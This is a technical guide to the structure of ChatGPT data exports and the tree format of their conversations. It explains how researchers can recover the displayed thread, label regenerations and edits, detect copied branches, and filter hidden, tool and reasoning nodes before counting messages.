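# Reconstructing Branched Conversations from ChatGPT Data Exports

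## What is in a ChatGPT export, and why is a conversation stored as a tree?

ChatGPT users can download their account data as a ZIP archive, called a data export. It mainly contains their chat history in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Each conversation is stored as a tree because users can request a new answer to the same prompt or rewrite an earlier prompt. When they do, ChatGPT adds the new text as a branch and keeps the old text in place.

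The tree structure hardly matters for a backup, but it matters a lot to researchers who collect exports from volunteers to count, for example, how often people ask for medical advice or how long their conversations run. Most such counts start from an ordered list of messages, and a branched conversation contains several possible lists. Researchers therefore usually have to turn the tree into one list (linearization) before counting, and two who do it differently can get different numbers from the same file.

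### How researchers come by the file

According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, users can request an export from ChatGPT's settings, under "Data controls", or through the company's Privacy Portal, a web form for data requests. The archive can take up to seven days to arrive. If the user requested it in settings, the download link then expires after 24 hours. Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts have the settings option, as do some university workspaces, but Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces do not. An export also cannot restore chats that the user has already deleted. A collection of donated exports will therefore underrepresent workplace use and omit chats that donors deleted.

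Researchers put up with this because the export goes back to a person's first conversation and includes timestamps and model names, which a screenshot or an interview would not. In the European Union, people also have a legal right to a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, the data protection regulation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the histories of 300 users who exercised this right. They had to share their conversations, but the other files were optional. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the same legal route with participants from Prolific, a platform for recruiting study subjects. Outside Europe, 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria uploaded their full exports for *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), for a total of 202,590 conversations, or about 160 per user.

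Donors may agree to share more than they realize, because a full history in a branched file includes the original versions of prompts they rewrote. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) covered participants' full query and response history. It also stated that the researchers could not delete a donated history later, because they kept no link between participants and their data.

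### The files, and how often they change

The two main files in a ChatGPT export are `conversations.json`, which stores the data as an array with one object per conversation, and `chat.html`, a page for reading the conversations in a browser. *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, Portable AI Memory's guide to importing chat histories into a common format, says the page uses a script to build its display from the JSON. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation of a conversion tool, estimates that this page alone can exceed 100 MB for an active account. It also lists several smaller files: an account profile, user settings, a manifest with the path and size of every file, and `message_feedback.json`, which holds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Images and uploads are stored beside these files or in folders.

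OpenAI changes the layout of the export fairly often. The 2025 post *ChatGPT Export Data organization has changed ... again, with no documentation*, on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the folders in an archive from early March were missing from the next one, and that the audio and many of the images were now loose files with long names ending in `.dat`. In mid-February 2026, OpenAI began splitting the conversations across `conversations-000.json`, `conversations-001.json` and so on, which broke programs that looked for a single conversations file. The developer of the converter ChatKeeper reported the split in the forum thread *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*.

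OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* still lists a single `conversations.json` file, or numbered files for larger exports. Epoch AI, a research institute that accepts uploads of chat histories, tells users that the file is in the `personal/conversations/` folder in current exports and at the top level in older ones. It is safest to search the whole archive for files whose names fit the pattern and read all of them.

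Changes in the summer of 2026 affected the contents of exports as well as their file names. Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.06.003-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026) reports that a change in late May restructured the messages inside the JSON, and that another in June removed the model's reasoning, generated images, and the replies to image requests. The developer had seen the loss of images and replies in their own exports and in at least one other user's, so its extent is unknown, though by October the firm had added warnings about incomplete exports to its software. Studies should therefore record the date of every export. If a prompt in a file from July 2026 has no reply, the export may have omitted it, and an older export from the same donor, if one exists, can show whether there was one.

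The export's viewer page has changed from `chat.html` to `index.html`. *Open-source tool for improving ChatGPT data exports* announced a utility that added a search panel to `chat.html`, which was still the page in the August 2026 exports its developer tested. By mid-November, OpenAI was describing `index.html` as the new viewer and mentioned `chat.html` only for earlier exports.

The part of the format that records branching seems to have survived these changes. *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, another forum post, presents a Python script and demonstrates it on an export dated 2 September 2026. The script opens `conversations.json` or its numbered parts, reads a conversation's `mapping` field, and follows the messages back from the one named in `current_node` to the beginning. The script worked, which is good evidence that `mapping` was still in place. It is weaker evidence for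 `current_node`, because the script sorts all the messages by time if that field matches nothing in `mapping`.

We infer the format from other people's scripts because OpenAI does not appear to publish a schema, a formal list of the fields with their types and meanings. In 2024 a forum user asked whether any documentation existed, in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, and the replies contained none. OpenAI's help pages describe the export only at the level of files. The new viewer includes explanations of the data, but the help page describes these as explanations of files and doesn't indicate that they cover the fields inside a conversation.

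So outsiders know the format mainly from inspecting exports. The most detailed account is *Data Models*, a field reference from the same conversion tool. The user who asked for documentation in 2024 also printed one message record in full. The field names match in both sources, but their meanings are less certain because inspectors have to guess them from the values. Portable AI Memory calls its own account "best-effort" and warns that the format may change without notice.

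### A small conversation as a tree

Take an invented conversation. A user sends the prompt u1 and receives the answer a1. She asks for another answer to the same prompt and gets a2. She goes on with u2, reads a3, sends u3 and reads a4. Then she scrolls back up, rewrites u2 as u4, receives a5 and stops. ChatGPT created the messages in the order u1, a1, a2, u2, a3, u3, a4, u4, a5, and the export arranges them like this:

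- root (no message)
  - u1
    - a1
    - a2 (regeneration of a1)
      - u2
        - a3
          - u3
            - a4
      - u4 (edited version of u2)
        - a5 (current node)

The *mapping* is the part of the exported conversation that lists all of this by identifier. Each entry is a *node*, and there are ten here, nine with a message and one without. A node holds its message, if any, the identifier of its *parent* (the node directly above it) and the identifiers of its *children* (the nodes directly below it). The *root* is the node without a parent. *Leaves* are nodes without children, here a1, a4 and a5. A node with more than one child is a *fork*, so u1 and a2 are forks. Nodes that share a parent, such as a1 and a2, or u2 and u4, are *siblings*.

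A *path* is the chain of nodes from the root down to a chosen node. The path to a4 contains six messages (u1, a2, u2, a3, u3, a4) and the path to a5 contains four (u1, a2, u4, a5). Beside the mapping, the conversation has a field `current_node` that holds the identifier of one node, here a5. That node is the *current node*, and the path to it is the *current path*. The remaining nodes, a1 and the run from u2 to a4, form *discarded branches*. "Discarded" describes only their position in the tree, since the user in the example read a4 and may have found it useful.

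One identifier is enough to mark a whole thread because every node except the root has exactly one parent, so there is only one path from any node up to the root. A script that started at the root would reach u1 and have to choose between a1 and a2. To recover the current path, a script therefore starts at the thread's last node, follows the parent links up to the root, and reverses the result.

"Tree" is the more exact word for the structure, because the `parent` field documented in *Data Models* holds only one identifier. *Data Models* itself calls the structure a directed acyclic graph, a broader class in which a node may have several parents. The file stores each link twice, once in the child's `parent` field and once in the parent's `children` field. An analyst can easily compare the two, and if they disagree, the file is damaged or missing nodes.

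Here are two of the ten nodes as they might look in the JSON. The short labels replace the real identifiers, which are long strings of letters and digits.

```json
{
  "title": "Example",
  "current_node": "a5",
  "mapping": {
    "root": {
      "id": "root",
      "parent": null,
      "children": ["u1"],
      "message": null
    },
    "a2": {
      "id": "a2",
      "parent": "u1",
      "children": ["u2", "u4"],
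      "message": {
        "author": {"role": "assistant"},
        "create_time": 1725500060.0,
        "content": {
          "content_type": "text",
          "parts": ["The second answer."]
        },
        "status": "finished_successfully",
        "weight": 1.0,
        "metadata": {"model_slug": "gpt-4o"}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

OpenAI's help pages do not explain why the company stores conversations as trees. The 2024 forum user supposed that the data existed mainly to generate the HTML page. The tree's parent links record which message each one follows. Here, u4 follows a2, and a5 answers a conversation made up of u1, a2 and u4. A flat list sorted by time would lose this. It would put a2 straight after a1, as if the assistant had replied twice, and u4 after a4, as if the user had read a4 and moved on to her next question. Three complete transcripts, one per leaf, would keep the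 same information, but they would take twelve messages instead of nine, and someone counting prompts would count u1 three times.

### The fields of a message

The mapping shows how messages connect. The details of each message are in the `message` object, and several of its fields are easy to misread.

`author.role` takes four values in *Data Models*: `user`, `assistant`, `system` for system-generated context, and `tool` for the output of tools such as web search. The example tree has only the first two. Real trees are often longer, because a single exchange can put extra nodes between the prompt and the answer. The record that the forum user printed is one of these extra nodes, a `tool` node in which an image generator returned a picture. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes its data as conversations and turns, but no known field of a node marks a turn, so the analyst has to build turns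 from nodes.

Both a node's role and its `content.content_type` are needed to tell what it is. Most nodes have the type `text` and store their words in a list named `parts`, while `multimodal_text` nodes mix words with images or files. Nodes with the role `assistant` also include `thoughts`, which contains the model's reasoning, and `reasoning_recap`, a short notice of how long the model spent thinking. A user's custom instructions, the standing preferences that apply across chats, appear as `user_editable_context` under the role `user`, so a study that counted every `user` node as a prompt would wrongly include them. The September 2026 script keeps only the roles `user` and `assistant`, and then drops both reasoning types.

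According to the field reference, a message with a `weight` of 1.0 is visible and one with a `weight` of 0.0 is hidden. The interface does not display a *hidden node*, though the node may have influenced the answer. An analyst has to keep hidden nodes in the tree while tracing the path, because deleting one would break the chain of parents, but can leave them out of the transcript afterwards.

`create_time` records when a message was created, in seconds since the start of 1970, so the value in the fragment falls on 5 September 2024. The field belongs to the message, not the node, so the empty root has none, and it can be null in other places. The conversation object has its own `create_time` and `update_time`, but these cannot replace a missing message time because a conversation may last months.

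The forum user's record has the `status` "finished_successfully", as does a2 above. This field should help separate complete answers from interrupted ones, but without a schema, one can learn its other values only by finding them in exports.

`metadata` is an open-ended collection of entries that vary from message to message. The most important one for researchers is `model_slug`, the short name of the model that wrote a reply. The conversation has a similar field, `default_model_slug`, but it can be "auto" or empty, and it doesn't show which model wrote a particular reply. If a1 and a2 differ in tone or substance, the first thing to check is whether they have the same `model_slug`. Some messages may lack one; Portable AI Memory tells importers to copy it only "if present".

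The forum user's record also has a `parent_id` inside its metadata, next to identifiers for the request, which is easy to use by mistake. The September script follows the node's own `parent` field, which is outside the message.

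## Which user actions create branches, and how can they be told apart?

Regenerating an answer forks the conversation at the prompt, adding a new assistant node under it beside the old answer. Editing a prompt forks the conversation at the message before it, adding a new user node under that message beside the old prompt. The example tree has a regeneration fork at u1 and an edit fork at a2. If the user had edited u1, the new version would have gone under the root, or under the last system node if there were any between the root and u1.

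Edits are better documented than regenerations. *Data Models* names edits as the cause of branches and doesn't mention regenerations. ChatJS's *Branching* describes both actions as adding a sibling, but it documents a different chat application, so it is only an analogy. The closest evidence is *ChatGPT Message Info*, a browser script by the developer MLR that draws a ChatGPT conversation as a tree. The script reads conversations from ChatGPT's live site, not from an export, but it relies on the same `mapping`, `children` and `current_node` fields. It treats siblings as successive versions and can start a new branch where a prompt has a second answer.

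### Tool calls and reasoning

Searches, code and reasoning usually add nodes to a chain without creating a branch. If the model ran code before answering u1, the export might contain a `thoughts` node, a `code` node with the call, an `execution_output` node with the result, and then the text of a1. Each has one child, so there is no fork. The `channel` field can help to find the answer in a long chain. *Data Models* gives `commentary` as the value for reasoning and `final` for the finished answer.

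Two entries in a message's metadata, `request_id` and `turn_exchange_id`, can show which nodes belong together. An optional setting in MLR's script merges consecutive system, tool and assistant nodes into one as long as either identifier matches. It also includes a node with no identifiers if the next node matches. The message record that a forum user printed in 2024 also had request identifiers, so at least some exports have similar data, but it isn't clear whether that data includes `turn_exchange_id`.

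Sometimes the extra nodes do cause a fork. MLR's script has a clean-up step for tool nodes that are not part of any merged run, which would catch a tool result that is an assistant node's second child. An analyst who treated every fork as a user's decision would miscount this one.

The script also repairs cases where a prompt has both its own answer and the user's next prompt as children. In the example, this would put u3 under u2, next to a3, though the user read a3 before writing u3. If the answer shares an identifier with the first prompt and the later prompt doesn't, the script moves the later prompt under the answer. MLR's comments contain no explanation for this structure. One possible cause is a feature described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that has let users redirect GPT-5.4 Thinking since March while it is still working on a response.

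### Retries, comparisons and interrupted answers

A user can also retry an answer with a different model, using a menu that OpenAI simplified for its Thinking and Pro models in March 2026. This presumably creates an ordinary assistant sibling with a different `model_slug`, but a different `model_slug` doesn't prove that the user chose the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, it moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models, so retrying an old answer in one of them after that used a new model even if the user hadn't chosen it. ChatGPT also falls back to GPT-5.4 mini when paying users reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it can switch automatically between Instant and Thinking. It is therefore safe to label such a branch "regeneration, model changed", but "user tried another model" would be a guess.

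Retries with an instruction, such as a request for a shorter answer, are harder to recognize. The export might include the instruction in a hidden node or in the new answer's metadata, or it might omit it. None of the format guides covers this. If the instruction is in a hidden node with the role `user`, a script that checks only the role will mistake it for a new prompt.

Side-by-side comparisons, in which ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better, are the biggest gap. *ChatGPT Export Format* and Portable AI Memory both list the files in an export, but neither lists one for comparisons. The closest file is `message_feedback.json`, but its documented ratings identify only the conversation, not the message or which of two answers the user preferred.

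When ChatGPT shows a user two answers to compare, the mapping might hold both as siblings or only the one the user picked, and no source confirms which. If it holds both, every comparison looks like a regeneration, and researchers will count regenerations that users never requested. If it holds only the chosen answer, the comparison leaves no trace. Researchers can't easily test this because OpenAI decides when to show a comparison. They could ask donors to take a screenshot whenever they see one, and look for both texts in the export.

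MLR's script suggests a possible way to tell regenerated answers from answers that ChatGPT produced for a comparison. The script doesn't start a new branch for a second answer if that answer shares an identifier with the prompt, which implies that the regenerated answers MLR saw had their own identifiers. Two answers produced for a comparison might both share the prompt's identifier, but nobody seems to have checked this.

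Stopped and failed answers do occur. In February 2026 OpenAI reported fixing a rise in streaming errors in GPT-5.2 Thinking and reducing interruptions in long Thinking chats. A stopped answer could leave partial text with a `status` other than "finished_successfully". If the user stopped the model while it was reasoning, the `finished` flag inside the `thoughts` node may be false. The `system_error` content type covers errors from tools, so a failed answer may not produce one. A failure could also leave the prompt with no reply, which in exports from the summer of 2026 looks the same as a reply the export omitted.

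Since 7 October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while still thinking and then add findings without another prompt, so an export could contain two assistant texts for one prompt even if the user never regenerated the answer. If the texts follow each other in a chain, the analyst should join them. If ChatGPT stores them as siblings, they will be hard to tell from a comparison.

### A rule for labelling forks

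The rule below applies to one fork at a time. It requires the complete mapping, including hidden nodes, because removing them first can obscure where a fork began.

1. From each child of the fork, follow the chain down to the first visible prompt or the first assistant message with text. Pass over hidden nodes, tool nodes, reasoning and custom instructions. Stop early at another fork or at the end of the chain. Record whether the child leads to a prompt, to an answer, or to an answer that broke off (the chain has an assistant node but ends before any text).
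2. If all the children lead to prompts, compare each prompt with the one before it in the `children` list. Label the pair an edit if the text or attachments differ and a resend if they are the same.
3. If all the children lead to answers or broken-off answers, look up from the fork. If the fork is a prompt, or has only hidden system nodes between it and the prompt above, label the children alternative answers and go to step 6.
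4. If one child leads to an answer and another to a prompt, compare identifiers. If the answer shares one with the prompt above it and the later prompt doesn't, label the fork a continuation. The user made no branch here.
5. Label everything else unresolved.
6. For alternative answers, compare the `create_time`, `status` and `model_slug` of each answer with those of the one before it. If they were almost simultaneous, label the pair a possible comparison. If the earlier answer broke off or has an unusual status, label the later one a retry after an interruption. Otherwise label it a regeneration, and note whether the model changed.

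The rule uses the order of siblings in the `children` list because the timestamps are unreliable. MLR found that a second version can have an earlier timestamp than the first, that a prompt can have a later timestamp than its answer, and that tool results often have no timestamp. A long gap between two answers is still informative, since a user needs a few seconds to read something and ask again. If the gap is negative, the pair should count as unresolved. No published threshold defines "almost simultaneous", so researchers have to choose one, report it, and check whether doubling it changes the results.

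In the example tree, u1 is a prompt and both its children lead to answers, so a1 and a2 are alternative answers. If a1 has the same model and status as a2 and is 40 seconds older, the rule labels a2 a regeneration. If the gap were 0.2 seconds, the rule would label the pair a possible comparison. Both children of a2 lead to prompts with different texts, so u4 is an edit of u2. The other nodes have at most one child.

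### Where the rule fails

If the user had opened u2 for editing and sent it again unchanged, the tree would have the same shape as before, with u4 next to u2, but she would have been asking for another answer. Answers a3 and a5 would then be responses to the same prompt after the same history, but a search for sibling answers would miss them because they have different parents. Resends therefore need their own label. If she had instead typed the same words as a new message at the end of the thread, there would be no fork, and the model would have had its earlier answer in its context when it wrote the second one.

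An edit can also look like a resend if only the text is compared. Since 25 March 2026, ChatGPT has turned pastes of more than 5,000 characters into attachments for Plus, Pro and Business users. If a user pastes a long report under the words "Summarize this" and then edits the message to swap in a corrected report, the two user nodes may have identical text. The difference is in `metadata.attachments`, where each record has an identifier, a name and a size. Comparing only the identifiers may make a resend look like an edit, because a second upload of the same file could get a new identifier.

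Custom instructions can hide an edit of the first prompt from MLR's script. They have the role `user`, so if the node that holds them is directly above the first prompt, editing that prompt adds another user node under a user node. The script doesn't count such a node as a new branch, so it would miss the edit. The rule above avoids this problem because it depends only on where the children lead.

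A tool node between the prompt and the answers is more difficult. Suppose ChatGPT searched the web before answering u1, and the export looks like this:

- u1
  - search call
    - search result
      - a1
      - a2

A script that looks for prompts with two answers finds nothing here, since u1 has only one child. The rule finds the fork but leaves it unresolved, because ChatGPT may have reused the search for a regeneration or written two answers for a comparison. If each answer had its own search, the fork would be at u1 and the rule would follow both chains down to the answers. The format guides don't specify which layout ChatGPT uses, and it might differ between tools.

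The best remedy is to use a test account. A researcher can regenerate an answer, edit a prompt, resend one unchanged, stop an answer halfway and retry with another model, noting the time of each action. An export requested afterward shows how the format works on that date. A study whose donors' exports span several months would need to repeat the test.

### "Branch in new chat"

On 4 September 2025, OpenAI announced a different kind of branching for logged-in web users, in a post that TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* reproduces. The user opens a message's menu and selects "Branch in new chat". According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025), ChatGPT then starts a new thread with the whole history up to that message and leaves the original unchanged. In the test described in BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot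 Can Match*, the new chat opened in another browser tab and appeared in the history as a separate chat. Its title began with "Branch", and a horizontal line followed the copied part.

So this feature should add a new conversation to the export without adding a fork to the old one. Suppose the example user selects it at a2, types u5 and receives a6. The export now has a second conversation with the path u1, a2, u5, a6. She has typed five prompts, but adding up the prompts in both conversations gives six because u1 is in both. The error grows with the length of the copied history, and branching often from one long chat could add hundreds of duplicate prompts to the count. It is also unclear whether the copy would include a1, which was not on her thread when she branched.

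The export may not link the two conversations, since the lists of export files include nothing for branches. By contrast, OpenAI's *Data Export* describes a file that gives the conversation identifier for each shared link. ChatGPT itself seems to keep some record of branching. Geekflare's *ChatGPT Web App Testing New “Branch from Here” Option* describes a label in a test version that would name the source chat, and *Conversation Graph*, a post on OpenAI's forum, mentions "lightweight branch indicators". The browser extension *ChatGPT Branch Tree*, listed on the Chrome Web Store, records branching as it happens and keeps the links on the user's own device. Its developer may have found no usable link in ChatGPT's data, or may have found this method easier.

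None of this rules out a link inside the conversation object, which has more fields than *Data Models* lists. Nor does any source establish whether copied messages keep their identifiers. An analyst can check both points in a donor's file:

1. Search each conversation object for the identifiers of the donor's other conversations. A match inside a chat that began with copied history probably marks the source.
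2. Index every node identifier and every message identifier, and look for any that occur in two conversations. The two are separate fields, and ChatGPT might renew one and keep the other.
3. If neither search finds anything, compare the text.

For the text comparison, the analyst gives each node a fingerprint of the whole history that leads to it. Let H be a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is almost certain to differ for different texts. For a visible user or assistant message n with parent p,

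h(n) = H(h(p), role of n, text of n)

and for any other node h(n) = h(p), with an empty value at the root. If two nodes in different conversations have the same fingerprint, the visible histories above them are identical. The method checks every branch of the source at once and visits each node only once. In the example, the fingerprints agree at u1 and a2 and differ from u5 onwards, so the copied part is two messages long.

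A matching prompt alone is weak evidence that two chats are related, since people often open chats with the same words. A matching long answer is much stronger evidence, because a model rarely writes the same long text twice. But in April 2026, OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which ChatGPT can have ready for common factual questions. Since then, two unrelated chats that open with the same question might get the same reply, so a pair that shares only one short factual exchange needs a closer look.

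Dates can support the match. If copied messages keep their original timestamps, they will be older than the conversation that contains them. If they get new timestamps, these will probably cluster at the start of the conversation. OpenAI's announcement also gives the earliest date for a branch, except for any accounts in the test. The title is less useful because it may have changed, and an ordinary chat about branches could have a similar one.

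Once two conversations are securely matched, the one with the later `create_time` is normally the copy. A study that counts prompts should count the shared part once, in the earlier conversation. If the donor has deleted the original, the copy is the only record of those messages, so they should be counted there. Branches of branches are harder to trace. If a third chat shares six messages with the second and only four with the first, it came from the second. If it shares four with both, the text doesn't show which one it came from.

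## How is the thread on the user's screen recovered?

The thread that opens when a user returns to a chat is normally the current path, and a short loop can recover it from the export. Turning that path into a transcript takes more work because it contains nodes that ChatGPT never displayed and often splits one answer across several nodes.

### The walk from the current node

In pseudocode, with two checks for damaged files, the walk up the parent links looks like this:

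```
path = []
seen = empty set
status = "complete"
id = conversation.current_node

while id is not null:
    if id is not in mapping:
        status = "missing node"
        leave the loop
    if id is in seen:
        status = "loop"
        leave the loop
    add id to seen
    add mapping[id] to the end of path
    id = mapping[id].parent

reverse path
return path, status
```

In the example tree, the loop collects a5, u4, a2, u1 and the root. Reversing that list and skipping the empty root gives u1, a2, u4, a5.

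The two checks inside the loop are for damaged files. If a2 were missing from the mapping, the loop would reach u4, fail to find its parent, and return u4 and a5. That would look like an ordinary conversation with one prompt and one answer, and only the status would show that the beginning is missing. An empty path means there was no usable current node, so the analyst needs a fallback.

*How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, the forum post with the September 2026 script, has both checks but doesn't record why it stopped following parent links, so it would print the two messages without a warning. The early Python script in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* handles a missing parent the same way but has no check for loops. If a damaged file had a loop, the script would add the same messages to its list until the computer ran out of memory. The user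 jack.northrup's version in that thread crashes on a missing parent, which is better for a study because somebody will notice the crash. None of these posts mentions a real file with a loop, but the check takes almost no work to add.

### Why the walk goes up

Only the way down involves choices, one at every fork. The number of complete paths in a tree equals its number of leaves, which is

1 + the sum of (children − 1) over all forks

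The example has two forks with two children each, so it has 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 paths. If a user regenerated twenty answers once each, the chat would have 21 paths.

A script that goes down the tree therefore needs a rule for choosing a child. In the example, "take the first child" gives u1, a1 and stops. "Take the last child" gives u1, a2, u4, a5, which is correct only because the branch the user used last was also the last one she created. If she had gone back to the version with u2 and sent a new prompt after a4, the current path would run through u2, but the last-child rule would still end at a5.

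MLR's browser script, which draws conversations as trees, finds the main branch by walking up from `current_node`, but its optional merging of assistant and tool nodes works downward and always follows the first child. This can cause an error if ChatGPT searched the web once and then wrote both a1 and a2 under the search result. If the search nodes and a1 share an identifier, the script merges them into one node and attaches a2 below it. The walk up from a5 then passes through the merged node, which puts a1 on the main branch even though the user had replaced it. The analyst can avoid this by recovering the path first and merging only nodes on that path.

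Some scripts don't walk the tree. *chatgpt json transcript to markdown using jq*, from April 2023, prints the entries of the mapping in file order. If the file lists the example's messages in order of creation, the output has all nine in one run, with nothing to mark the branches. The result may be fine for a conversation without forks, so someone who tests such a script on a few simple chats could easily miss the problem.

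### Does OpenAI's own viewer do the same?

In `chat.html`, a function named `getConversationMessages` very probably recovers the thread on the user's screen. *ChatGPT export (HTML) sort and add a table of contents*, posted by yetanotherchris in March 2025, includes a modified copy of the code that draws the page. For each conversation, that code calls the function and prints whatever it returns. The post doesn't include the function, so it doesn't show how the function picks the messages.

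The early forum script partly fills the gap. Its main function, `get_conversation_messages`, has the same name in Python style and walks up from `current_node`. The person who started the forum thread wanted to recreate the conversations as they appear in `chat.html` and had tried pasting the page into ChatGPT to find out how the page's code worked, so the Python function may well be a translation of OpenAI's. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the converter documentation, describes the same walk for its own tool.

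One user's experience also fits. In *Missing UI bug on Prompt/Response Cycle selector*, a 2026 forum thread, a user who could no longer switch between versions of a message on ChatGPT's site reported requesting an export to get the other versions back. They found only the current dialogue. They didn't identify the file they opened, but it was probably `chat.html`, since they had no programming experience and that file is made for reading.

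If so, the missing responses were probably in the download. The first poster in the early thread blamed the trouble with pasting `chat.html` on a very long line of JSON data, which suggests that the page contains the full conversations and its script displays only part of them. To search all of the data, a user can open the file in a text editor and look for a phrase from an old answer, because a browser search covers only the displayed text.

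An analyst can also settle the question about the walk by opening the file in a text editor, searching for `getConversationMessages`, and reading the few lines that follow. The check is worth repeating for `index.html`, the newer viewer, because all of the evidence above concerns the old one.

Even a viewer that follows the right path may not show everything the user saw on screen. ChatKeeper's developer noted in the same thread that conversations that use Canvas (ChatGPT's document editor) or web search need a lot of processing that OpenAI's viewer doesn't do.

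### Which nodes to leave out

A path from a recent export can easily have twice as many nodes as there were messages on the user's screen. The following filter checks each node on the path against the rules in order and applies the first one that fits.

| Kind of node | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | No message, or a message with no text, file or image | Drop |
| Custom instructions | Type `user_editable_context`, or a `system` node marked `is_user_system_message` | Store separately |
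| Hidden | `weight` of 0.0 | Store separately |
| System | Role `system` | Store separately |
| Reasoning | Type `thoughts` or `reasoning_recap` | Store separately |
| Tool call | Role `assistant`, type `code` | Store separately |
| Tool result | Role `tool` | Store separately, but show any picture |
| Prompt or answer | Anything left with the role `user` or `assistant` | Show |

"Store separately" means that the node stays in the data, with its identifier and its position on the path, but does not appear in the transcript. An analyst will need these nodes to work out later why an answer took a certain form.

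Reasoning is a borderline case because users can see some of it. The ChatKeeper developer describes it as text that flashes by while the model works, followed by a line such as "Thought for 15 seconds". ChatKeeper has included it in its transcripts since version 1.2.2. A study of how people react to answers should probably leave it out, since most of it has disappeared by the time the answer is complete. But a study of whether users notice expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning might need it.

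Pictures are an exception to the rule for tools. When a user asks for a drawing, the picture may be in a `tool` node, and to the user it is the whole answer. Canvas may need a similar exception. If the export stores a document's text in a tool call, dropping the call would remove the essay a user asked for and leave only the sentence announcing it.

The `weight` rule is the least tested part of the filter. The field's meaning comes from a converter's field reference, and none of the scripts on OpenAI's forum uses it. The easiest check is to open a few conversations from a test account and compare them with the transcript message by message. The sample should include a web search, some code, an uploaded image, a generated image and a voice chat, because almost any filter handles plain text chats correctly.

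### Several nodes, one answer

Suppose that u4 in the example asks how much money someone would have after ten years of saving €200 a month at 3% interest. The model runs a short program to work it out. Instead of going straight from u4 to a5, the path might then look like this:

| Node | Role | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| u4 | `user` | `text` | The question |
| n1 | `assistant` | `thoughts` | Notes on which formula to use |
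| n2 | `assistant` | `text` | "I'll calculate that." |
| n3 | `assistant` | `code` | The program |
| n4 | `tool` | `execution_output` | 27948.28 |
| n5 | `assistant` | `reasoning_recap` | "Thought for 15 seconds" |
| a5 | `assistant` | `text` | "You would have about €27,950." |

The filter leaves three messages, u4, n2 and a5, but the user saw only a question and one answer. The analyst then starts a turn at each visible prompt and joins all the visible assistant text up to the next prompt. Here n2 and a5 become a single answer of two short paragraphs.

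The analyst filters before joining adjacent assistant nodes because n4 would otherwise separate n3 from n5 and leave the answer in two pieces.

Joining by position is reliable on most single paths, but it can fail when ChatGPT writes without a new prompt, as it does when its Tasks feature sends scheduled messages. If the export stores two of these messages in a row, the analyst would join Monday's reminder to Tuesday's. Different request identifiers or a gap of many hours between two texts are reasons to keep them apart. MLR's script uses the identifiers instead of position, so it would probably get this case right. However, it puts all the text it finds in a chain into the merged node, including the program in n3. This is useful for inspecting a conversation but makes the answer longer than the one on the screen.

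Neither the early Python script nor the September script joins the parts of an answer. Both would turn the seven nodes above into three messages, u4, n2 and a5, and the September script would print "3 visible user/assistant messages" at the top of the page. In a study, this error would make answers look shorter and more numerous than they were. It would grow with the use of tools, and so probably over time, because models have come to use tools more. A researcher could then mistake a change in the file for a change in how people talk to ChatGPT. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports rates per message for 391,562 messages, and any such rate depends partly on what counts as one message.

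### Where the scripts differ

The forum scripts follow the same path but differ in almost everything after that, including how they handle custom instructions. The early Python scripts are meant to keep these instructions, under the label "Custom user info", by looking for `system` messages with the entry `is_user_system_message`. In the newer layout, the instructions have the role `user` and their own content type, so the same scripts drop them because they accept only the type `text`.

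The most polished of the early scripts also has a bug that stops it from skipping ordinary system messages. It changes the author's name from "system" to "Custom user info" before it checks for "system", so every system message with text appears in the transcript as if the user had written it in their settings. The later version by jack.northrup avoids this by checking the original role.

The September script has no rule for custom instructions. It keeps messages with the role `user` and looks for their text in `parts`, so it prints the instructions as a message from "You" if their text is stored there and skips them if it is stored in other fields. *Stream, analyze, and export ChatGPT conversations to Markdown, text, or JSON*, a command-line tool, puts the instructions in a block above the conversation, which seems best for a reader. By default, the tool also shows the model's thoughts,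 which the September script leaves out.

The scripts also mishandle tool results. The early scripts don't filter by tool role, so a result with the type `text` appears as a message from "tool". The September script drops every `tool` node, including any with a generated picture, so the user's request for the picture seems to have no reply. It also unintentionally drops code written by the model. According to the comments in MLR's script, code nodes keep their text outside `parts`, so the September script finds nothing to print.

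The early scripts lose the most on prompts with images, because they accept only the type `text` and a prompt with a photo has the type `multimodal_text`. If a user uploads a picture of a rash and asks whether it needs a doctor, the script drops both the picture and the question. It keeps the answer, so the assistant appears to give medical advice unprompted, and a count of medical questions would miss this one.

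Even with plain text, the early scripts read only the first item in `parts`, so if a message's text is split across two items, the transcript omits the second. Accepting `multimodal_text` wouldn't be enough to fix the scripts, because the image may be the first item and the question the second. The September script joins the text from all the items. It also keeps messages that have only an attachment, because a user can upload a file without typing anything.

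The display code that yetanotherchris copied from `chat.html` also goes through every item. It prints audio transcripts with a label, and prints "-Deleted-" where it can't find a file. Researchers should also mark missing files, so that anyone who later rates the conversation knows when an answer referred to an image they can't see.

The PowerShell version in the early thread has a different flaw. It follows the parent links correctly but then sorts the messages in descending order instead of reversing them. Each message in its list has only an author and text, with no time or position, so sorting can't restore their order. The person who posted it wrote that it does the same thing as the Python script, and it appears to on a quick read of the code.

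Any script should keep each node's identifier in its output. HCODX's *ChatGPT Exporter* offers a simplified JSON file that gives only each message's role, content and time. This file is much easier to work with than the original, but researchers can't use it to find an answer's siblings or check whether a filter removed too much. Researchers who receive such files from donors have to trust the converter's decisions.

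### What the user saw, what the model received and what the file holds

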